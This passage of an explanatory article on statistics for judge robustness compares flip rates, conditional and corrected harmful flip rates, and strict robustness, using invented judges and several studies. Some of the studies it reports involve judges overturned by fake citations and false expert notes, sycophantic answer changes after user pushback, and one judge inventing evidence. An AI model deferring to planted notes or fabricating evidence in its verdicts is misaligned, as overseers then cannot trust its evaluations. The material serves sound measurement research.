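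This share is hard to interpret. Only three of the five kinds of rewrite were certified, because the other two deliberately altered the policy slightly. If half the records are clear and flips are spread evenly over records and rewrites, 30% of flips will fall in this group. Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol were within a point of that, and only DeepSeek, at 43%, was well above it. The count also includes flips that would have occurred on a repeat run without any rewrite. GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips beyond these, yet 31% of its flips fell in the group, which lowered its Policy Invariance Score, the researchers' summary measure.

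Weng and colleagues treat 18% to 43% as an upper bound, because moving an exception may make a different rule stand out. Without the rewrites that move an exception, the range is 15% to 34%.

On clear records alone, the excess was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini. All four were significant, so ambiguity does not explain the effect.

Even a flip on a clear record can be an improvement. In the researchers' example, an agent correctly refuses a plainly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe every time it read the original policy, then called it safe after the policy's exceptions were moved, although none of them applied. The second verdict seems right, though the researchers count the change as a measurement failure.

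### What the excess flip rate misses

One of the rewrites that altered the policy put the conditions for "safe" before those for "unsafe". GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts then flipped towards "safe" significantly more often than towards "unsafe" (p = 0.003). The excess was only 0.5 points, but it ignores direction, so it can be small even when flips favour one verdict.

Suppose a judge picks a certain option with probability p on the original prompt and q after the cue, and each verdict is an independent draw. Two verdicts on the original prompt differ if the judge picks the option the first time but not the second, or the second time but not the first:

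repeat flip rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If the second prompt contains the cue, the probability of a flip is:

flip rate with the cue = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q − 2pq

Subtracting the first from the second gives:

excess = p + q − 2pq − 2p + 2p² = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

The true shift is q − p. The other factor, 1 − 2p, lies between −1 and 1, so the excess is never larger in magnitude than the true shift. At p = 0.5, the excess is zero whatever the cue does. If a judge was guessing and the cue makes it always pick the worse answer, half of its verdicts will differ from the original ones, the same fraction as without the cue.

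The excess can be negative even when the cue has a real effect. If a cue raises the probability of an option from 0.7 to 0.9, the verdict becomes more predictable. The repeat flip rate is 42% and the flip rate with the cue is 34%, so the excess is −8 points, although the true shift is 20 points. Across many items, negative values like this cancel positive ones.

In the invented example, half of S's 80 guesses and half of W's 180 change on a second try, so the repeat flip rates are 4% and 9%.

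| | Judge S | Judge W |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flip rate with the citation | 12% | 11% |
| Repeat flip rate | 4% | 9% |
| Excess flip rate | 8% | 2% |

By this measure, the citation moves S four times as much as W. But W's 2% comes entirely from the 20 wrong verdicts that the citation corrected, and leaves out the 90 correct verdicts that it turned wrong. If the tester repeated the original prompts, W's guesses would produce 45 harmful flips and 45 helpful ones. With the citation, they produce 90 harmful flips and no helpful ones. The total is 90 in both cases, so the excess on these items is zero.

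Lukassen and colleagues also show that the excess can understate a cue's effect but not overstate it, as long as chance flips are equally common with and without the cue. If chance and the cue act independently, dividing the excess by 1 − 2r, where r is the repeat flip rate, corrects the understatement. They decided against this correction because independence is unlikely and the division magnifies noise. It would hardly help with W, raising the excess only from 2% to about 2.4%. W's randomness is all on the items that the cue decides, so chance and the cue are far from independent.

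A low excess is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the repeat flip rate is high. In the policy study, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest overall excess and the highest repeat flip rates.

The study's choice of reference verdict may have lowered the excess further. Weng and colleagues used the majority verdict from the three original runs as each item's reference. A single run disagrees with a majority less often than with another single run (26% versus 32% for a judge that picks one option 80% of the time). If they compared each rewrite's verdict with the majority, subtracting the disagreement rate between single runs removes too much.

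### Signed shifts and neutral controls

A signed shift avoids the blind spot. The tester chooses a target, such as the answer the cue favours, and measures how much more often the judge picks it with the cue than without. For a single item, this is q − p. If the target is the worse answer, the signed shift equals the loss of accuracy, which was 8 points for S and 7 for W.

The tester does not have to subtract repeat flips from a signed shift, because on average they move as many verdicts towards the target as away from it. But a signed shift can also hide real effects that move verdicts in opposite directions, because they cancel out.

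Some perturbations also need a neutral control as the baseline instead of a plain repeat. If a perturbation adds a note to the prompt, verdicts may change because of the note's content or simply because a note was added. A neutral control separates these effects by adding a similar note with irrelevant content. Lukassen and colleagues added notes that gave one of the assistants an identity, such as "Female" or "Refugees", and used "Software engineer" as the control. Among typed decision models, the judges that return probabilities, the median excess was 3 points for the identity notes and 4 for the control. The identities themselves therefore seem to have had no additional effect on how often verdicts changed.

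Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, combined a neutral control with a signed shift. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compared 100 pairs of answers at temperature zero, and the researchers then questioned the verdicts in a follow-up message. Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. But a message arguing for the answer the judge had rejected changed 49% of verdicts, rising to 74% when the message claimed that experts disagreed.

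Every message in this test supported the answer the judge had rejected, so the test cannot show whether the judge moves towards the supported answer or abandons its verdict whenever someone questions it. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran another test in which the supported answer did not depend on the first verdict. The messages made verdicts less stable, changing 19.4% of them, but did not on balance move them towards the supported answer. The judges picked that answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after the neutral request. The reported signed shift was −0.018, or about −2 percentage points.

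The two flip rates are hard to reconcile. About half of the messages in the second test must have supported the rejected answer. If 49% of those had changed the verdict, as in the first test, they alone would have produced a flip rate of about 24%. The tests probably differed in more than the choice of target.

### Testing whether an excess is real

A small excess can arise by luck. Lukassen and colleagues check for this with a permutation test within items. Suppose the tester has four further verdicts on an item, one from repeating the original prompt and three from perturbed versions. If the cue has no effect, all four are equivalent to replies to the same prompt, and any of them could have been the repeat. The test labels one at random as the repeat, does the same for every item, and recalculates the excess. It does this 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled excess is at least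 as far from zero as the real one. If this is rare, luck is an unlikely explanation.

This test uses the excess, so it too would fail to detect the citation's effect on W's guesses. McNemar's test would detect it, because 90 of the flips in those guesses are harmful and none are helpful.

For judges with very little noise, even a few flips can be statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues found a significant excess in 81 of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test. They reported a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess was above 5 points, which was true of 43 of the 88 combinations.

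The intervals come from a bootstrap. Each round draws items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size, and then recalculates the excess. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 rounds. Weng and colleagues used a refined version of this method.

The bootstrap has to resample whole items, keeping each item's verdicts together. If one rewrite of a policy flips the verdict on a borderline record, another rewrite is more likely to flip it too. Treating the two flips as independent would make the interval too narrow.

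A noisy judge gets a wider interval, so its biases are harder to confirm. Solar Decide had the fewest confirmed biases of the eight typed decision models, but seven of its twelve tests were inconclusive. It also changed about one in ten verdicts when the researchers repeated a prompt based on a user question.

### How many items and reruns are needed

Weng and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with a repeat flip rate of 5%, a tester needs about 185 items for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 5 points, and about 477 for an excess of 3 points. Their formula treats the repeat flip rate as known, but in practice the tester has to estimate it, so a somewhat larger sample would be safer.

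The number of reruns depends on what the tester wants to know. With a few hundred items, two or three runs per item are enough to estimate the average repeat flip rate. When Weng and colleagues went from three runs to six, no judge's rate changed by more than 0.4 points. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for a published leaderboard. Yagubyan found that getting a stable majority verdict on each question required eleven trials.

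Estimating p and q for a single item takes many more runs. As Ayyagari notes, if a judge never picks a particular answer in five runs, its true probability of picking that answer could still be as high as about 45%. A tester would have to rerun both the original and the perturbed prompt many times to learn how a cue affects individual guesses like W's. It would make sense to use the extra runs on items where the judge has already given different answers.

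## Should sensitivity be counted only where the judge was right?

A tester who cares mainly about harm can ignore helpful flips and count only the correct verdicts that become wrong. There are two natural totals to divide that count by:

unconditional harmful flip rate = harmful flips / all items

conditional harmful flip rate = harmful flips / items the judge got right before the perturbation

Clean accuracy links the two:

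unconditional rate = clean accuracy × conditional rate

In the invented example, the fake citation turned 100 of S's 900 correct verdicts wrong and 90 of W's 570.

| | Judge S | Judge W |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean accuracy | 90.0% | 57.0% |
| Conditional harmful flip rate | 11.1% | 15.8% |
| Unconditional harmful flip rate | 10.0% | 9.0% |

W has slightly fewer harmful flips than S, but it also had far fewer correct verdicts before the perturbation, so its conditional rate is higher. The two measures rank the judges in opposite orders only because the gap in accuracy is large. S's accuracy is 1.6 times W's, which outweighs W's conditional rate being 1.4 times S's.

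### The case for conditioning

Zhou and colleagues argue for the conditional rate in JudgeBiasBench, their benchmark of twelve cues, because it separates bias from error. A judge makes an error when it misjudges the quality of an answer, for example by preferring one that gives the square root of 36 as 7. It is biased if its verdict shifts systematically with something irrelevant to quality, such as a citation. If the judge was already wrong before the citation was added, its wrong verdict afterwards is no evidence that the citation misled it. They therefore leave those items out, and call the resulting conditional harmful flip rate the Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR). They criticise CALM's robustness rate for not separating bias from error.

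The pairs of answers come from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of human preferences. Seven of the cues concern style: length, citations, attractive formatting, confidence, agreement with the user, emotional tone and specific detail. For these, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. Two cues change the context, one by claiming that most people prefer the worse answer and the other by inserting a line of apparent second thoughts before it. Another cue shows the worse answer first, and the last two add a statement of gender or race to the better answer. Two human experts checked 100 of the style rewrites that passed filtering and agreed that 97 preserved the original order of quality.

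The study covers eleven generative judges, which write their verdicts as text, and seven discriminative judges, which are reward models. The table gives examples that show the range, and its last column gives the published number of harmful flips divided by the total number of items.

| Judge | Type | Clean accuracy | BSR | Unconditional rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general LLM | 83.9% | 10.2% | 8.5% |
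| Qwen2.5-7B | general LLM | 71.8% | 26.9% | 19.7% |
| JudgeLM-7B | LLM trained to judge | 53.4% | 31.6% | 16.9% |
| Prometheus-7B | LLM trained to judge | 66.1% | 42.4% | 27.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama | reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% | 19.6% |

Claude had the lowest BSR of the generative judges and Prometheus the highest. Three of the four LLMs trained specifically to judge exceeded 30%, but only one of the seven general-purpose LLMs did, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reward models ranged from 11.4% to 26.6%, but they were tested on only nine of the cues, so their overall figures are not strictly comparable with those of the generative judges. They were more sensitive than the generative judges to statements of identity. One reversed 55.0% of its correct verdicts when the better answer mentioned the writer's race.

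The two reward models in the table have almost the same clean accuracy, but one has twice the BSR of the other. A tester who looked only at clean accuracy would miss this difference.

The reversal between S and W also occurs with two real judges, Qwen2.5 and JudgeLM. JudgeLM lost a larger share of its correct verdicts, while Qwen2.5 had more harmful flips in total. But JudgeLM was right on 53.4% of items, and random guessing would score 50%, so many of its correct verdicts may not reflect any ability to tell the answers apart.

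The BSR also excludes helpful flips, which affects how to read the paper's proposed remedy. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples containing the cues, and its BSR fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, but its accuracy was higher with the cues (77.4%) than without them (72.1%). These figures imply that harmful flips made up about 8% of all items and helpful flips about 13%, so the cues still changed roughly a fifth of the verdicts, mostly for the better. A judge that had learned to mark down any answer with a citation or attractive formatting would show the same pattern, because the style cues in this benchmark always appear in the worse answer.

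### A false note to a judge that can check the work

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) used the conditional rate on judges that should be hard to mislead. Each judge received the full record of an AI agent's actions, plus tools to run code, query databases and inspect files, and had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The tasks came from five datasets with automatic checks that supply the right verdict.

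The researchers ran each judge three times on each item and took the majority verdict. They then ran it three more times with a false note in the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. For example, if the judge's majority verdict was "completed", the note said the expert had found unmet requirements.

In the paper's headline result, the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. On single datasets, the share ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on software fixes to 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, although the 77% is based on only 47 correct verdicts. The two middle columns below are calculated from the counts of flips in both directions, which are given in an appendix.

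| Judge | Clean accuracy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy after harmful flips only | Accuracy after all flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38.4% | 64.7% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 10.7% | 32.8% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 23.9% | 46.2% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28.4% | 41.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

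The four judges are within six points of each other in clean accuracy, so the choice of denominator doesn't change their order here. The note itself makes a large difference. Opus is the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it if only harmful flips are counted. The column that counts only harmful flips also gives each judge's strict robustness, which is the share of items it judged correctly both with and without the note.

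Sonnet's 78 harmful flips and 81 helpful ones almost cancel, so counting both leaves little net change in its accuracy. Brown and colleagues treat this last column as the effect of a stale or mistaken note that could point either way. It probably overstates that effect, because every note in the experiment contradicted the judge. A note that pointed at random would agree with the judge about half the time and presumably change little in those cases, so Opus would lose about 7 points of accuracy instead of 14.

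All four judges abandoned a larger share of their wrong verdicts than of their right ones. The evidence may have partly kept them from leaving correct verdicts, or they may have been less sure on the items they got wrong. The harmful flip rate alone would not have shown this difference, and it can also make a defence look better than it is. When the researchers told Sonnet not to rely on any earlier review in their test of defences, its harmful flip rate fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

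### Lucky guesses in the denominator

The conditional rate is meant to cover only items that a judge can get right, but a single correct verdict doesn't establish that, since it may be a lucky guess. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions, adding a sentence to the prompt that named a source that had supposedly chosen a particular wrong option. GPT-5.4 gave that option in 21.4% of its valid answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20.8%. Among questions that each model had first answered correctly, the figures were 10.1% and 14.2%, reversing their order. Conditioning removed the cases where a model would have chosen the wrong option anyway, but the researchers acknowledge that it did not remove lucky guesses.

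Random variation in a judge's verdicts can produce a high conditional rate without any bias. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right on every item, independently each time, and the cue has no effect. On 1,000 items, it gets about 600 right the first time. When the tester sends those 600 again with the cue, the judge has a 40% chance of being wrong on each, so about 240 correct verdicts become wrong, a conditional harmful flip rate of 40%.

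In general, let p be the chance of a correct verdict on an item without the cue, and q the chance with it. Both can differ from item to item, and E means the average over all items. An item produces a harmful flip if the first verdict is right and the second is wrong, which has probability p(1 − q). So:

conditional harmful flip rate = E[p(1 − q)] / E[p]

If the cue has no effect, q equals p, and what remains is pure noise:

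conditional rate with no cue effect = E[p(1 − p)] / E[p]

This is regression to the mean. The items a judge got right include some it got right by chance, so if we select only those items and run the judge again, it returns to its usual performance.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models the same moral questions many times, then deliberately inserted one of a model's less common answers into a conversation and had a simulated user push back. Nine of the ten models readily went back to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user said. The researchers conclude that a flip rate taken from such answers mostly measures the model's tendency to return to its usual answer, rather than deference to the user.

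### Correcting for luck

To find the effect of the cue, the tester can subtract the rate that noise alone would produce:

corrected rate = E[p(1 − q)] / E[p] − E[p(1 − p)] / E[p] = E[p(p − q)] / E[p]

The tester can calculate the corrected rate without estimating p for each item. The tester sends the original prompt twice and the prompt with the cue once, and uses the first run only to select the items that the judge got right. On those items, the corrected rate is the judge's accuracy in the second run of the original prompt minus its accuracy with the cue. Luck in the first run does not inflate this rate, because the second run played no part in the selection.

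In the example, S's 900 correct verdicts include 40 lucky guesses. Half of these guesses, or 20, would be wrong on a second try. W's 570 correct verdicts include 90 lucky guesses, so 45 would be wrong.

| | Judge S | Judge W |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conditional harmful flip rate | 11.1% | 15.8% |
| Part that repetition alone would produce | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| Corrected rate | 8.9% | 7.9% |

The order of the judges reverses again, but the gap is now only one point. With 1,000 items, its standard error is about 1.5 points if the judges' errors are independent, so a real test could not show which judge is more sensitive. The uncorrected gap of 4.7 points would have been statistically significant, so a tester who skipped the correction would have had seemingly strong evidence that W was more sensitive, even though half of W's rate was noise.

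The unconditional rate contains the same noise. Removing it there gives E[p(p − q)], which is 8.0% for S and 4.5% for W.

Unlike the excess flip rate, the corrected rate can detect a cue's effect on items where the judge is guessing evenly, because the tester now counts flips in one direction only. If the cue makes the judge get all of these items wrong, p is 0.5 and q is 0, so p(p − q) is 0.25. The formula assumes that repeated verdicts on an item are independent, which would not hold if verdicts were cached.

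### Does a majority of three solve the problem?

A majority of three runs is a more reliable baseline than a single run, and Weng and colleagues also used a majority of three for their safety judges. Brown and colleagues argue that when both conditions use majorities, any change comes from the note rather than noise.

How much a majority of three runs helps depends on how often the judge is right on a single run. If that probability is p, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). At p = 0.9 this is 97.2%, so if the cue does nothing, comparing two majorities gives a conditional rate of 2.8% instead of 10%. At p = 0.6 the majority is right only 64.8% of the time, and the rate falls only from 40% to 35.2%. At p = 0.5 a majority of three is no better than a single run. With majorities, W's conditional rate would still be 15.8%.

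Requiring all three clean runs to be correct works better, because a judge guessing at even odds would pass only one time in eight. In the example, the conditional rate would then be 8.0% for S and 4.5% for W before any further correction. However, the tester has to discard more items.

Noise probably affects the results of Brown and colleagues. They ran three of their four judges at a temperature of 0.7, and in one worked example the three clean runs split two to one. They do not report how often a second set of three clean runs would have given a different majority, and the correction requires that figure.

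Another of their tests puts a rough upper limit on the noise. They replaced the expert's note with a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the agent's work. Averaged over judges and datasets, the remark overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note. The remark also contradicted the judge, so it is unlikely to have caused fewer flips than noise alone would. Noise can therefore hardly account for more than about 11 of the 31 percentage points.

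The judges' written reasoning also suggests that the note influenced their verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 records had reached a database, then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence". Three people classified 97 harmful flips from the records of both runs. By majority, they attributed 73% to this kind of deference, 18% to a less thorough investigation and 9% to invented evidence.

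The finding for the hedged remark is weaker. Brown and colleagues stress that the remark overturned some correct verdicts in every combination of judge and dataset, but repeating the clean runs would probably have overturned some too. If a fifth of a judge's correct verdicts were on items it had a 60% chance of getting right, and its verdicts on the rest never changed, noise alone would overturn 7% of its correct verdicts.

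### When two judges are right about different items

Even without noise, conditional rates compare judges on different items. S's rate covers 900 items and W's covers 570. If the items W gets right are mostly easy, a cue is less likely to reverse its verdicts on them. This makes W, the weaker judge, look less sensitive, while lucky guesses make it look more sensitive, and a tester cannot know in advance which effect is larger.

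One remedy is to compare judges only on items that both got right. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, which tests whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. They moved an instruction about the reply's format from the user's objection to the original question. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of abandoned answers by 14.3 points on the 42 questions it had answered correctly, and by 19.0 points on the 36 of those that a second model had also answered correctly. On the other six, the rate must therefore have fallen by about 14 points on average. With so few questions, Gupta and colleagues rightly put more weight on the contrast with the second model, whose rate fell by 7.8 points on the same 36.

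A shared set shrinks as the tester adds judges, and it still contains lucky guesses unless the tester selects items on one run and measures sensitivity on another. It can also leave out the stronger judge's weaknesses. If the 60 firm verdicts that the citation overturned for S all concern items that W got wrong, a shared set would exclude them all, and S would look more robust than it is.

Two judges can also be right about the same item with very different confidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) treats a flip as happening when the push from a suggestion exceeds the initial lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one. A model may therefore flip less often only because it started with a larger lead. To account for this, the study sorts the items a model knows into five equal groups by lead and compares suggestions within each group.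 Testers could compare judges in the same way if the judges return probabilities.

Always taking the most probable answer hides these differences without removing them. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly once in this mode, whether the correct answer had a probability of 51% or 99%. This mode can also hide the effect of a cue. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that gives in to the cue on 20% of random draws would appear never to give in, so they drew 20 answers per question.

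A model can change its answer even to a question it has answered consistently. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, a user's mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's earlier answers were close to evenly split than when all 21 agreed. But all 21 agreed on most questions, and those questions still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most.

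### Which question each rate answers

The rates for S and W differ because they measure different things. The last row covers only items that the judge always gets right without the cue, of which there are 860 for S and 480 for W.

| Question | Rate | Judge S | Judge W |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Of all items, how many go from right to wrong? | unconditional | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| If the judge was right once, how likely is it to be wrong with the cue? | conditional | 11.1% | 15.8% |
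| How much of that is due to the cue? | corrected | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| How often does the cue overturn a verdict that the judge reliably gets right? | firm verdicts only | 7.0% | 0.0% |

The last question is closest to what Zhou and colleagues want the BSR to measure, and the only one on which the two judges differ clearly. It also takes the most work to answer, because the tester must find out which verdicts are firm. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, faced a similar problem when they looked for questions on which a new version of GPT did better or worse than the old one. They cite an earlier study of smaller models in which testing with single answers missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. Xu and Wu asked each question 50 times per model, and counted a change only if it was statistically significant and moved the success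 rate by at least 20 points. When they randomly shuffled the answers between the two versions 1,000 times, this rule almost never found a change.

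## How can a weak judge look robust?

The fake citation overturned none of W's firm, correct verdicts, and W's flip rate was slightly lower than S's. Yet W was wrong on 43% of items before the citation was added. A weak judge can get good robustness scores because its mistakes stay the same, because it ignores what it reads, or because it has few correct verdicts for a perturbation to overturn.

### Mistakes that do not move

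When a judge gives the same wrong verdict twice, the item counts as a success for consistency but not for strict robustness. The difference between the two scores is therefore the share of items with a repeated wrong verdict.

| | Judge S | Judge W |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consistency | 88% | 89% |
| Strict robustness | 80% | 48% |
| Wrong both times | 8% | 41% |

Separating harmful flips from helpful ones doesn't expose mistakes that a judge makes both before and after a perturbation. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of nine models by researchers at Meta, sorts changed verdicts into corrective and corrupting ones, but notes that a judge can also stay wrong without changing its verdict.

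In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both consistency and strict robustness for seven judges. They started with 2,092 questions on medicine, law, maths, science, logic and general knowledge, each with a known correct answer. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question with one deliberate error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. Each pair of correct and flawed answers came in three versions: plain, rewritten in a more formal style, and with the flawed answer padded to about twice its length. The judges saw each version with the answers in both orders.

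A judge's profile consists of eight scores. Four give its accuracy on the four kinds of error, and three give its strict robustness to changes in style, length and position. The eighth is the share of its correct verdicts for which its written reason identifies the planted error. Li and colleagues chose the strict criterion because a judge that is reliably wrong is no more usable than an unstable one. An appendix sets it beside plain consistency (all figures are percentages):

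| Judge | Style, consistent | Style, strict | Length, consistent | Length, strict | Position, consistent | Position, strict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.3 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 85.5 | 93.7 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.0 | 87.1 | 85.3 | 93.7 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.4 | 93.2 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 92.5 | 86.5 |
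| GPT-4o | 95.5 | 90.3 | 66.7 | 62.0 | 87.3 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.1 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 83.0 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.6 | 82.8 | 58.6 | 51.0 | 80.9 | 61.0 |

GPT-4o-mini kept the same verdict on 80.9% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. This included 61.0% where it was right both times and 19.9% where it chose the flawed answer both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the flawed answer both times on only 1.6% of pairs.

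Many of GPT-4o-mini's stable errors probably come from a preference for long answers. The position figures pool all three versions of each pair, including the one with the padded answer, and a judge that favours longer answers will pick the padded one in either position. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since GPT-4o-mini was right on about 86% of plain pairs but only 71% of all pairs. A strong length bias can therefore raise a judge's consistency score for position.

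On style edits, GPT-4o scores higher than Claude Sonnet on consistency (95.5% to 95.1%) but lower on strict robustness (90.3% to 93.7%). With about 2,000 items, the 3.4-point gap in strict robustness is larger than sampling error would explain, but the 0.4-point gap in consistency is well within it, so consistency doesn't distinguish the two judges here.

### Why strict robustness is not enough either

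The obvious objection to strict robustness is that it mixes stability with accuracy. If every verdict is simply right or wrong, the relationship is exact:

strict robustness = average accuracy − flip rate / 2

Average accuracy here is the mean of the judge's accuracy before and after the perturbation. Each flip consists of one right verdict and one wrong one, so it adds half an item to average accuracy. Subtracting half the flip rate from average accuracy therefore gives the share of items the judge got right both times. This is 86% − 6% = 80% for S and 53.5% − 5.5% = 48% for W.

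Two very different judges can therefore get the same score. One that is right 80% of the time and never flips has a strict robustness of 80%, and so does one that is right 90% of the time and flips on 20% of items. If the perturbation is an order swap, the second judge is much easier to work with, because a tester can show it every pair in both orders and send the disagreements to a human, and all the remaining verdicts will be correct. This check can't identify which 20% of the first judge's verdicts are wrong, because that judge never flips.

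Data from Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy strongly influences the strict score. Ranking the seven judges by strict robustness to position gives almost the same order as ranking them by how well they spot invented facts (rank correlation 0.93). Li and colleagues also found that the position rankings are similar across six benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.87, but some of that agreement may only reflect that accurate judges tend to be accurate on every benchmark.

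Strict scores also depend on which model wrote the flawed answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-4o as the writer for 200 of the questions, strict robustness to position fell by 12.5 to 34.2 points, depending on the judge, but the ranking of the judges barely changed.

Reporting both numbers solves most of the problem. Their difference gives the share of stable mistakes, and together they determine the average accuracy. Counting harmful and helpful flips separately also requires the clean accuracy.

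### A judge that always accepts

A judge that accepts every answer without reading it has a consistency of 100%, and its excess flip rate and conditional harmful flip rate are both zero. Its strict robustness equals the share of answers that are correct, so that can be high too.

Some real judges come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of those models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

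Accuracy hides this because only 7.5% of the feedback is invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching invalid feedback, rejecting 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback, so its accuracy comes to about 82%. A majority vote of all 14 models did not help, as it rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

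Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, score judges separately on invariance, the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that change it. A judge that always gives the same verdict, which they compare to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit scores 0 on invariance and 1 on sensitivity.

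The lower of the two scores is zero for both of those useless judges, which is enough to identify them as broken, whereas the average would be 0.5 for both. Chen and colleagues' claim that no single score can separate a valid judge from a broken one is therefore true of an average but too strong in general. However, a single score cannot show which kind of test the judge failed.

A tester can also trade one quantity for the other. Suppose a judge grades answers and the tester sets the pass mark. If the mark is low enough, every answer passes and invariance is perfect. Chen and colleagues therefore collected graded verdicts, set the pass marks themselves and compared judges at similar levels of invariance.

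One study tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, such as from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more forceful, such as by changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators determined how each edit affected the correct verdict. The judges had an invariance of 0.945 but a sensitivity of only 0.319, so they missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdict. All seven were better at noticing wider claims than more forceful ones, by 12 points overall.

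### Few correct verdicts left to lose

A judge that starts with a low score cannot fall far, which is called a floor effect. W is right on 57% of clean items, so its unconditional harmful flip rate cannot exceed 57%, while S's could reach 90%.

It appears when the seven judges move from JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, to JudgeBench-Pro, whose 1,178 pairs contain cues designed to mislead. The table gives the judges' strict robustness to position on both sets. The second and fourth columns of figures are calculated from the scores and losses that Li and colleagues publish.

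| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8 | 71.4 | 15.4 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6 | 63.1 | 18.5 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4 | 15.6 | 50.8 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 11.0 | 40.1 | 78% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.8 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7 | 7.5 | 28.2 | 79% |

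GPT-4o-mini and Llama lose more than three-quarters of their scores, compared with half for Claude Sonnet. They look more robust than Sonnet when the loss is measured in points because their scores were low to begin with. Haiku loses by far the most points, and Li and colleagues single it out as fragile, but it loses about the same share of its score as the three judges below it. The two benchmarks do not contain the same pairs, so some of each loss may come from harder questions rather than the misleading cues.

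Dividing by the starting score follows the same logic as the conditional harmful flip rate and has the same weakness, because lucky guesses inflate the starting score, especially for the weakest judges. A judge that decided every verdict by coin toss would have a strict robustness of 25%, not far below GPT-4o-mini's starting score.

### Adding tests in which the verdict should change

Dev and colleagues ran the directional and invariance tests of their Judge Reliability Harness on four judges and four benchmarks. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, the judges gave the expected verdict 83% of the time when the harness repeated unchanged items, but only 50% of the time on responses rewritten to break the rubric. For a yes-or-no verdict, 50% is no better than guessing. Each judge saw only about ten items per test, so the average is more informative than the individual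 scores, which ranged from 30% to 70%.

The harness scores every test, including the tests of stability, by whether the verdict matches the expected label. A judge that gave the same wrong grade every time would therefore score zero for stability. On a benchmark of school essays graded from 1 to 6, the average score for "stochastic stability" was 37.5%. This means that the judges' grades matched the expected ones 37.5% of the time, and doesn't imply that the judges changed their grade on most repeats.

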